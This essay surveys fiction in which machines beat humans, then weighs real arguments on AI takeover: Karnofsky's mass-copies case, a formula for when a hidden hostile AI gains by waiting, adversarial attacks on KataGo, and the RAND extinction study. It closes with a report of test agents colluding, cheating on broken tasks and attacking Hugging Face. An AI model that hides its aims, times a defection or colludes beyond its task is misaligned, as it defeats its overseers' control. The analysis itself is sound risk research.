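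### Closing the exits

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a takeover in which nobody revolts. Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. He finds a rival shop run by small black machines called humanoids, which offer their services for free. Their one rule, the Prime Directive, is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm.

The humanoids replace the police officers and the bank clerks, and they put Underhill out of business. They forbid anything that might hurt someone. They make suicide impossible and operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, is their inventor. He built them after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He designed them so that no human could misuse them, which means he can't correct them either. He and Underhill aim a beam at the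 distant planet that controls the humanoids, but the attack fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back cheerful and remembers nothing of his earlier life. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

Williamson keeps the reader's attention by removing one freedom at a time. A sensible person might accept each of the early steps, such as free help around the house. By the time Underhill wants to refuse, the humanoids already control everything he would need to fight them.

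His machines also lack the usual weakness of a film villain. Captain Kirk could trap Nomad in a contradiction because Nomad was damaged, but the humanoids do exactly what their inventor asked. *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, the Libertarian Futurist Society's essay on the story's 2018 induction into its hall of fame, presents the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov. In 1942, Asimov had written laws that stopped his fictional robots from harming people. Williamson looked at these well-behaved robots from another angle instead of going back to the older, monstrous kind.

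In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson said the theme he wrote in his notes was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He had begun with a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive everything that would kill a man. He wrote the story just after the Second World War, when people had begun to fear that inventions made with good intentions might end in disaster. Years later, he recognised his own childhood in the story. He grew up on an isolated ranch, where his family protected him so anxiously that he felt trapped by people he loved and so couldn't hate.

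In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine uses more violence to keep people from escaping its control. The American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines soon exchange messages that no human can follow.

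The humans in the film then try one sensible thing after another:

- They cut the link. Each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and by the time the governments restore the link, it is too late to save a Soviet town.
- Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, secretly meets his Soviet counterpart. The machines find out and force Soviet agents to kill the other man.
- Forbin's team feeds Colossus a program meant to overload it. It has the programmers responsible shot.
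- Technicians begin replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. Colossus lets them carry on, then announces to the world that it has been watching and detonates two warheads, killing thousands of people.

Forbin and his colleagues celebrate when the plan to disarm the missiles begins, and the audience has good reason to hope with them, but the plan fails. Colossus can win without being brilliant because it controls the missiles and watches everyone. Its makers gave it that power before the contest began, when they made the decisive mistake of building a defence system that nobody could switch off.

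### Defiance in defeat

At the end of the film, Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with love, and he answers "Never!" The novel ends less firmly, with "Never?"

The climax of Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is an act of defiance. The war computers of three superpowers have merged into one mind, AM, and killed all but five people. AM hates its makers because they gave it a mind but no freedom to move or create. It has kept the five alive for 109 years to torture them, and it won't let them kill themselves.

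The survivors have no chance of defeating AM, so the story depends on the smaller question of whether any of them can escape. In an ice cave, the narrator, Ted, realises that AM can't stop them from killing one another. He and another survivor, Ellen, kill the other three with icicles, and he then kills her. AM can't bring the dead back. In revenge, it turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that can't harm itself and has no mouth.

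Ellison said the ending showed a spark of humanity that will "do the unspeakable in the name of kindness". The ending also gives readers a surprise, a moral choice and a partial success, although the machine has already won the war. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention gave the story the Hugo Award, one of the field's main prizes, in 1968.

AM draws heavily on human villains. It has immense power, but it wants revenge, and because it would rather torment people than get rid of them, Ted has a chance to act against it. The superintelligence Yudkowsky describes wouldn't care enough about humans to keep five of them alive.

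### A late revelation

Some films seem to tell an ordinary story about beating a machine, then reveal near the end that the heroes have been losing all along.

In *Terminator 3* (2003), a computer virus is spreading through civilian and military networks. Under pressure from his superiors, the US Air Force general in charge of a new defence program, Skynet, brings it online to remove the virus, which Skynet turns out to have created. John Connor and the general's daughter Kate race to a mountain bunker to blow up the system's core, but find only an old fallout shelter for officials. The dying general sent them there to survive, and the nuclear war begins while they are inside.

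In *Terminator 3*, Skynet wins by getting humans to give it control of their military systems, which is a far more plausible plan than sending an assassin. The film still spends most of its running time on car chases and fights with another assassin, and the heroes win those fights. It ends with Connor answering the frightened voices on the shelter's radio.

In Ridley Scott's *Alien: Covenant* (2017), the machine wins by posing as another android. A ship carrying 2,000 sleeping colonists finds a planet where an android called David has killed the inhabitants and bred monsters. David looks exactly like Walter, the ship's android. The two fight, and the film cuts away before showing who wins. The survivor returns to the ship, helps kill the last monster and settles the heroine, Daniels, into her sleeping pod. As the pod closes, she realises that he is David and that he can now experiment on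 the colonists. Viewers who guessed the switch earlier know of the danger before she does, as in *Psycho*.

In *Upgrade* (2018), written and directed by Leigh Whannell, an attack kills Grey Trace's wife and leaves him paralysed. An inventor implants a chip called STEM in his spine. STEM lets him walk again, talks to him and fights for him while he hunts the killers. Grey gets a hacker to free STEM from its inventor's control, then learns that STEM arranged the attack because it wanted a human body. STEM traps his mind in a dream in which his wife is alive and takes control of his body.

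These endings are powerful largely because humans usually win. Suppose a viewer expects the humans to win 80% of the time, as they do in Boyd's list. By Ely and colleagues' measure of surprise, a human victory then moves her belief by 0.2 and a machine victory by 0.8. If machines won half the time, either ending would move it by 0.5. If a studio made every film like *Upgrade*, audiences would soon suspect the helpful chip from the start.

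### A hero who helps the machine

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the machine wins because the hero helps it. Caleb, a young programmer, wins a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan. Nathan has built a robot called Ava and wants Caleb to judge whether she really thinks. Ava seems to fall in love with Caleb. During power cuts, when they appear to be unobserved, she warns him that Nathan is a liar. When Caleb discovers that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, he agrees to help her escape.

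Nathan then reveals that he has been watching them on a battery-powered camera. He says that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile, and that the real test was whether Ava could use him to get out. But Caleb suspected the surveillance and has already reprogrammed the doors to open in a power cut. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, repairs herself with parts from older models and leaves Caleb locked inside, begging her to release him. She takes the helicopter meant for him and disappears into a city crowd.

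Ava in *Ex Machina* may be the best example in popular film of what it might be like to meet a capable adversary. She plans, hides her aims and works out what each man wants. She has no magical powers, and she is physically weak enough that Nathan breaks off her forearm before he dies. For most of the story, viewers have the same evidence about her feelings as Caleb does, and many want her to escape. Since she wins only her own freedom, Garland doesn't have to show a war or explain how the world fell.

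Most reviews were very good, but some critics disliked the last act. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought it turned a film of ideas into a corny slasher, and The Hollywood Reporter's found the ending muddled and rushed. Garland had kept the budget as low as he could so that he would have complete creative freedom and could avoid conventional action scenes.

### Do sequels take the victory back?

Williamson and Jones both wrote sequels, and they treated their machines' victories very differently.

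John W. Campbell, the editor who published "With Folded Hands", was fascinated by psychic powers and wanted them in the sequel, *The Humanoids*, which came out as a serial in 1948 and a book in 1949. A physicist named Clay Forester joins a band of rebels with powers the humanoids lack, such as mind reading and teleportation. He and a girl named Jane travel across space to attack the machine brain that directs the humanoids. Forester learns to create matter by thought, but he can't use this power to destroy, and a former colleague has already helped the humanoids build a better brain. The humanoids also alter Forester's mind. He wakes 30 years later, free of emotions he now thinks were misguided, and sees no reason to resist.

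Readers have disagreed ever since about whether this is a defeat. The Kirkus review of a 1996 reprint of *The Humanoids*, which contains both works, contrasts the first story's "chilling dystopian conclusion" with a more hopeful novel. Some summaries say the humanoids lose. Williamson said he had intended a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people the machines had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He admitted the ending was ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He had seen reviews from about 50 newspapers, and no two reviewers had read it the same way.

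At the end of Williamson's *The Humanoids*, the humanoids are still in charge, having beaten opponents who can move objects with their minds. How readers have taken the story is less clear. They can find it comforting only if they trust a narrator whose brain the humanoids have altered. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, told Williamson that the book was the best non-technical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to behave.

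Jones let the humans win in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Colossus has ruled for five years and has ended war and poverty. It has a cult that worships it and secret police who behead its enemies. Forbin has accepted its rule, but his wife, Cleo, belongs to the resistance. She picks up a radio message from Mars offering to help destroy the computer. The police arrest her, and Forbin agrees to carry on in her place. The Martians supply a mathematical problem that no human can understand, and it wrecks Colossus, much as Kirk's riddles wrecked the computers he faced.

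The victory over Colossus is a disaster. With its last words, Colossus warns Forbin of a threat from space. The head of the resistance immediately tries to make himself dictator, and two objects leave Mars for Earth. In the third novel, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians explain that they disabled Colossus so they could take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

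Both sequels needed something from outside the first story to give humans a chance. Williamson used psychic powers and Jones used a more advanced civilisation. Neither writer gave the machine a weakness that ordinary people had overlooked, so the reasons humans lost in the first stories still hold.

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" changed more when it became a computer game in 1995. Ellison helped write the game and wanted players to be able to lose nobly but never win. The released version still has an ending in which the player shuts AM down and humans sleeping on the Moon can return to Earth. Players who spend many hours on a game expect some way to finish it.

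### Do audiences stay away?

Little evidence suggests that audiences refuse to watch machines win. The takings below are approximate, and the figure for *Colossus* covers only the cinemas that the trade paper Variety tracked.

| Film | Budget | Takings | How the machine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | $2 million | $0.3 million | It rules the world |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | $187 million | $433 million | Nuclear war begins |
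| *Ex Machina* (2014) | $15 million | $38 million | It escapes |
| *Alien: Covenant* (2017) | About $100 million | $241 million | It controls the ship |
| *Upgrade* (2018) | $3–5 million | $17 million | It takes the hero's body |

*Colossus* was the only outright failure, and its ending probably wasn't the main reason. The film had no major stars, and Universal gave it a test release in New York with no publicity, then withdrew it and brought it back under a different title. Critics mostly liked it, although the Chicago Reader's Dave Kehr wrote that it lacked an effective ending. In 1980, the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade.

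*Terminator 3* ends in nuclear war, while the next three films in the series all end with the heroes winning at least the immediate battle. Even before adjusting for higher ticket prices, *Terminator 3* earned more than *Salvation* (2009, about $371 million) and *Dark Fate* (2019, about $261 million), and almost as much as *Genisys* (2015, about $441 million). Arnold Schwarzenegger's return and the long wait since *Terminator 2* must have helped it.

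*Alien: Covenant* is the most discouraging case for a studio. It earned about 40% less than the previous film in the series, *Prometheus* (2012), and its American box office fell by about 70% in its second weekend. Bad word of mouth about the ending might explain some of that, but so might disappointment with the rest of the film.

Box-office figures can't settle the question, because most people buy a ticket without knowing how the film ends. An unhappy ending can affect ticket sales only through reviews, word of mouth and repeat visits. Studios can also drop unhappy endings that preview audiences hate, as happened with *Little Shop of Horrors*, so the films in the table may be the ones whose endings worked.

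Printed stories cost far less to produce than films, and their authors risk bleak endings more freely. Writers voted "With Folded Hands" into a collection of the best science fiction novellas published before 1965, and NBC adapted it for radio in 1950. Prize voters and devoted readers may tolerate bleak endings better than families choosing a film.

### Takeover stories by writers on AI risk

Some people who worry about AI takeover have written stories about it. They want the machine's victory to be believable, so they can't rely on a twist, a villain with a grudge or a hero who nearly wins. The three best-known examples spend more time on how the machine acquires its goals, and why nobody stops it in time, than on any fight.

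"It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) is a short story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Its title parodies Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. "Clippy" is also a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. In the story, a researcher at a large technology company starts a routine experiment, and the system it produces becomes much more capable than anyone realizes. Its training data includes text about the imaginary Clippy, and it begins to reason as if it were that AI. It escapes onto the internet, copies itself and destroys humanity.

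The story has almost no characters, and the researcher matters mainly because he starts the experiment and isn't paying attention. Branwen replaces the contest with technical explanation. He bases the plot on published research on neural networks, and a second version links a large share of its words to references. Readers who know the field get a kind of suspense from recognising each piece.

The story's weak point is that so many things have to go right for the machine. A system clever enough to escape might still fail at a later step, or somebody might notice the strange network traffic. Branwen introduces the story as a way to stretch readers' imaginations, using only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. That defence is reasonable for a single story, but using known elements doesn't show that the whole sequence of events would work.

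A group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It reads more like a history of the near future. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to help build the next, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By autumn 2027, researchers have found evidence that the latest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario splits into two endings.

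In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes itself so useful that officials trust it with the economy and the armed forces. It then makes a deal with the Chinese AI, and the two governments believe the deal has brought peace. By the time the machines kill nearly everyone, humans have given up any means of resisting. The takeover resembles the one in "With Folded Hands" but is faster and more deceitful.

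In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts, confirms that it has been lying and shuts it down. The company then builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive and grow rich, although a handful of officials and executives end up with enormous power. People win because they act while they can still turn the machine off, not because they outfight a superintelligence. This makes the ending an unusual example of a human victory without a beatable antagonist.

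Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as their best guess. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but they warn that it makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario: How realistic is it?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the scenario was a work of fiction whose vivid detail made it more convincing than it deserved to be. A long series of events is less likely than any one of them. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). This argument is close to Yudkowsky's own warning about *The Matrix*.

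Kokotajlo's group had already admitted that its uncertainty grew sharply after 2026, and compared its task to predicting the course of a third world war. It thought the scenario was still worth writing, because a concrete story shows people where their expectations conflict. Marcus's calculation gives only the chance of one particular path. The chance that machines take over by any path could be much higher, though the scenario alone can't show how much.

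Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the race ending more directly in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that it gives the hostile machines astonishing abilities while everyone else's defences barely improve, when a world with that much technology should also be better at detecting disease, protecting computers and resisting persuasion. In the scenario, however, the machines already run much of the technology that people would use to defend themselves. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether other people would have their own strong AI that stayed on their side, and a story can assume either answer.

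Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI named Sable with an invented method that makes it much better at thinking for long stretches. Sable realises that its aims differ from its makers' and hides this. It escapes, gathers money and human helpers, and brings about a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it for treatment. It still needs people to run factories and power stations, so it gets rid of them only once it can do without them.

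The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives away the ending of its story. Readers follow the private reasoning of Sable, an AI, while the staff of Galvanic, the company that built it, see only a successful product. The suspense comes from wanting to warn them. The staff aren't villains, and most of them do ordinary jobs reasonably well.

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review *More Was Possible* (2025) that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't properly defend the idea of a sudden leap in ability. If systems improve gradually, people might get useful warnings and learn from smaller failures. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as the book's authors, replied that its argument doesn't depend on an explosive leap. Sable, the AI in the book's story, doesn't race to build a smarter successor at first, because it can't be sure that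 the successor would share its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the story with the argument about Stockfish, and present Sable as only one of many routes to the same ending. This protects them from complaints about the pandemic or the human helpers, but the story then adds very little evidence for the ending, so the case for that ending has to rest on the arguments in the rest of the book.

Even an author who sets out to be realistic is under pressure to tell a good story. Williamson told McCaffery that a science fiction writer may choose the least probable event over the most probable one because he wants the unexpected. One unexpected element in Branwen's story is that the machine models itself on a cartoon paperclip.

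## Would a capable machine adversary lose the way film villains do?

People who complain about beatable villains assume that a real hostile machine would be much harder to beat than Skynet or Ultron. If they are wrong, films in which humans win teach audiences something close to the truth. Nobody has fought such a machine, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from arguments about numbers and secrecy, from board games and from a study of how humanity might die out. Since July 2026 it also includes a real attack by hundreds of AI agents working together.

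### Why humans might lose

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that humans facing a hostile superhuman intelligence would probably suffer "a total loss". He compared the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*.

These comparisons involve different advantages. Stockfish beats the child by choosing better moves with the same pieces. The 21st century would win through its weapons and industry, since people in the 11th century had much the same brains. Only the *Australopithecus* comparison is about a better mind, and modern humans would have better tools there too. All three show what happens when the gap is enormous, but not that a real AI would have such an advantage. An AI would also start without factories or soldiers, on computers that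 humans own.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks humans could lose even to machines no cleverer than themselves. He argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, where he asked whether AI systems would succeed if, for whatever reason, they worked together to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky's argument relies on the difference between training an AI system and running it, since training takes far more computing power. He assumed that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of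 the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and grow into the billions.

People could still switch off the servers, so copies of the AI would need servers that nobody could reach. Karnofsky expects them to recruit human allies to rent property for them, or to disguise what they are doing on a company's own machines. He doesn't think rival AI systems would protect people. If the systems are willing to cooperate against humans, he argues, all that matters is how many there are and what they control.

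In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies would do the work of roughly 10 million to 100 million people if nothing slowed them down. He adds that the physical world, or the software they have to use, may well slow them down.

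These figures are strong evidence that an AI workforce could be very large. They are much less useful for predicting who would win, because Karnofsky assumes that all the copies take the same side. If half of them worked for human defenders, the contest would look more like the one Vitalik Buterin had in mind when he criticised *AI 2027*.

### Waiting for a better moment

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares hostile machines to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids small, doomed attacks on the government until it sees a real chance of winning. Until then, the machines behave well, and people give them more work and more control. Yudkowsky and Soares build *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including the story of Sable, on the same idea. If these writers are right, there would be no final battle, because people would already have lost by the time they knew they had an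 enemy.

A little algebra shows when hiding makes sense. Suppose a machine has a chance p of winning if it attacks today and a larger chance q if it waits. Suppose also that there is a chance d that people will expose or replace it while it waits. It does better by waiting when

q(1 − d) > p

Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of winning if it attacks now and a 60% chance if it attacks in two years. If people have a 30% chance of stopping it before then, waiting gives it a 42% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.7). If they have a 95% chance of stopping it, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it should attack now, even though it will probably lose.

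This is a reason to doubt that a hostile machine would always stay hidden. A company that replaced its models every few months and examined them closely might make d so high that a machine would gain nothing by waiting. Its attack would then be early and weak, a bit like those in films. Skynet's last gamble in *The Terminator* also fits the formula, since waiting can't improve its chances. A machine could also misjudge its odds and attack too soon. In either case, people might get the practice that Yudkowsky thinks they won't.

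Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since revolutions also have warning signs and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly. The formula doesn't settle this, because nobody knows the value of d, which would be hard to measure for a machine that was good at hiding.

People could also lose to AI without being attacked. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an expert who thinks extinction could come quickly, through a "rogue AI" like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, or through what he and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control. He thinks disaster may be more likely than not unless AI development changes course. A gradual loss would be even harder to film than a sudden one, and nobody could prevent it in the last act.

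### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Very strong programs can have weaknesses nearly as silly as the one in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, where the robots collapse when they see a pug.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by playing against it repeatedly. The attacking program could check what KataGo would do in any position but had no access to KataGo's inner workings, and KataGo did not learn from the games.

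The first attack got KataGo to end the game too early, when the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a simple rule and trained the attacker again, and it found a better method. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

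A program using the ring trick won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

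KataGo's developer began training it against the trick in December 2022, and the original attack mostly stopped working. But the attacker trained further and won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: versions of KataGo that had practised against the trick for longer, a program trained through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a Go program built on a different kind of neural network. The first two defences worked against the attacks the program had trained on, but newly trained attacks beat all three.

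In the table below, "search" is roughly the number of possibilities the defending program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64. The figure for the December 2023 version's most careful play comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work written by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defending program | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
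| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

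Looking further ahead helps the defender, and the repaired versions were harder to beat than the original. But an amateur can learn to avoid the ring in minutes, while the programs still hadn't learned to avoid it in general after many thousands of practice games.

This is the best evidence that humans could beat a machine that is far better than they are at the contest. It is also a reasonable defence of the screenwriters who give a powerful computer a fatal blind spot. A trick that beats one of Karnofsky's several hundred million copies might beat the rest, as with the robots and the pug.

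But the victory depended on conditions that film heroes don't usually have. People had played with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program found it. Finding it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker could also lose any number of games while it learned, without alerting KataGo that it was being studied.

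AI companies are in a better position than film heroes because they can run copies of their own systems and look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. This weakens the claim that people would get only one try but doesn't refute it. The Go program KataGo plays the same way whether or not the game matters, whereas a capable adversary might recognise a test and behave differently in a real fight.

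### How much of a head start do humans need?

The ten-year-old in Yudkowsky's example starts her game against Stockfish with the same pieces as the machine. But in a war between humans and AI, humans would start with nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations. Chess players can test how much such a head start is worth by playing "odds" games, in which the stronger side begins without one or more of its pieces.

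Much of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program with versions that specialise in odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played a match of slow games against Leela, which started without a knight. Larry Kaufman, who works on Leela, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game to play, so he could not lose the match. In October, Blass (2025), who posts on the same forum, wrote that the best humans would still beat Leela at these odds if each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. He added that Kaufman and others on the Leela team expect it to win one day without a rook, which players usually count as worth five pawns to a knight's three.

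Humans do much worse when they have to hurry. In the *Queen for Knight challenge*, Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight, leaving the human about six pawns ahead. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who is very strong at fast chess, had the best result at the time at the fastest pace on offer, two or three minutes per player. He scored 8 points in 30 games.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), human wins against the program generally averaged more than 70 moves, and even one extra second per move helped the humans a great deal. Leela often steered towards blocked positions where its opponents couldn't use the extra material they started with unless they gave some of it back.

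Even with an extra rook, humans have to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reviewed the games with a computer measure of accuracy and found that nobody who scored below 97% had won. Some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Leela tended to gradually reduce the human's lead until one serious mistake by the human made the game close, and then won after the human made several smaller mistakes.

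Benjamin, with a three-pawn lead and hours to think, did better than Drozdowski, who had a six-pawn lead but only minutes. So time may matter as much as material. If Amodei is right about the speed of future AI systems, human defenders would often have little time to respond, except where machines had to wait for something physical, such as a delivery or a construction crew. Programs also keep getting better at playing with fewer pieces. About ten years ago, the best one was roughly level with a typical grandmaster in fast games when it started without a knight.

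Chess leaves out much that would matter in a real conflict. Both players can see the whole board and know that the game has begun, and neither can collect extra pieces beforehand. In Karnofsky's scenario, the machines gather resources by earning money and taking over jobs for years before anyone knows there is a contest. On the other hand, people in a real conflict might be able to shut the machines down, an option that Leela's opponents don't have.

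### Losing control and dying out

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could go beyond defeating humans and kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the project with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

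Vermeer's team concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone even by launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Disease was a more plausible threat. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but an AI might be able to make the whole planet uninhabitable if it could produce enormous amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it.

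An AI would need four things to succeed, on Vermeer's account:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going once there were no people to maintain it

It would fail if it lacked any one of these four. He concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction, and that somebody might build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

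*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, argues that the RAND study set the wrong threshold because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom wipe out a population. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do. The reply also objects that RAND's team tried to guess the plans of a mind much cleverer than their own, and gave no reason why it would keep to three methods.

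The distinction between control and extinction is sound, and it is the main limit on what we can learn about AI takeover from RAND's result. The Dutch example is weaker because German troops had already invaded the country when the German command threatened to bomb another city. The occupation ended five years later because the Netherlands had allies that Germany had not defeated. A machine that controlled the whole world would leave no such allies, but it would have to make every government give in, including those with nuclear weapons.

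Vermeer's findings suggest that a nuclear war started by a computer would probably leave survivors, as it does in the *Terminator* films, but he gives no reason to think the survivors would go on to win.

### Does intelligence turn into power?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a step in most of the pessimistic arguments by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans are far more powerful than they were in prehistory because they have better technology, although their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep gaining abilities this way, with AI among their tools. They think policy should concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring power, whether or not the systems become more intelligent.

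Yudkowsky's comparison with the 11th century therefore counts against his own argument. A brilliant mind without access to modern roads, mines, laboratories and factories would be in a much weaker position. Things like these make up most of humanity's head start in the chess comparison.

Karnofsky would probably accept much of this, since the machines he describes don't win by thinking alone. On Cold Takes, he predicts that people will give AI systems control of company decisions, vehicles and perhaps military drones because it will be profitable. Colossus won because it had this kind of access. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people will withhold access when their competitors grant it than about what intelligence can do.

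### Do films make machines too powerful?

Other critics think that films err in the opposite direction, by making machines much more powerful than real ones would be. In the weeks after Yudkowsky's TIME article, Matt Parlmer, who founded the machine-tool company GenFab, accused him and people who agreed with him of not understanding the technology. "Many things are coming, Skynet is not one of them", he wrote, in a post quoted by BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, thought that Yudkowsky was overstating the risks, and encouraged his staff to experiment with AI tools. In *Scientific American*, Vermeer calls the machine that wipes out humanity "a popular sci-fi cliché".

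Parlmer and Thompson mostly said that a conflict is unlikely or that the benefits of AI matter more. Neither argued much about who would win such a conflict, so their remarks are no defence of films in which humans beat Skynet.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns particular abilities. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* can get into almost any computer, Ultron moves easily across the internet, and Nomad can sterilise a planet. Films skip the obstacles that real systems face because they are dull to watch, but a real system needs computing power, electricity and a way into each network it attacks, and somebody usually pays for the computing and electricity.

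So the same film can exaggerate a machine's power and underrate its judgment. The Entity breaks into nuclear arsenals, which is extremely hard, and then makes the obvious mistake of telling its enemy where it plans to hide. A viewer who noticed only one of these could come away thinking that AI can do anything, or that it is stupid.

### What the agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a copy of an AI model that carries out a long task on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

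OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to test how well they could find and use weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as set, and some of these agents looked for a way to cheat. They discovered traces of one another and began to exchange messages. More than 50 agents had joined in within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

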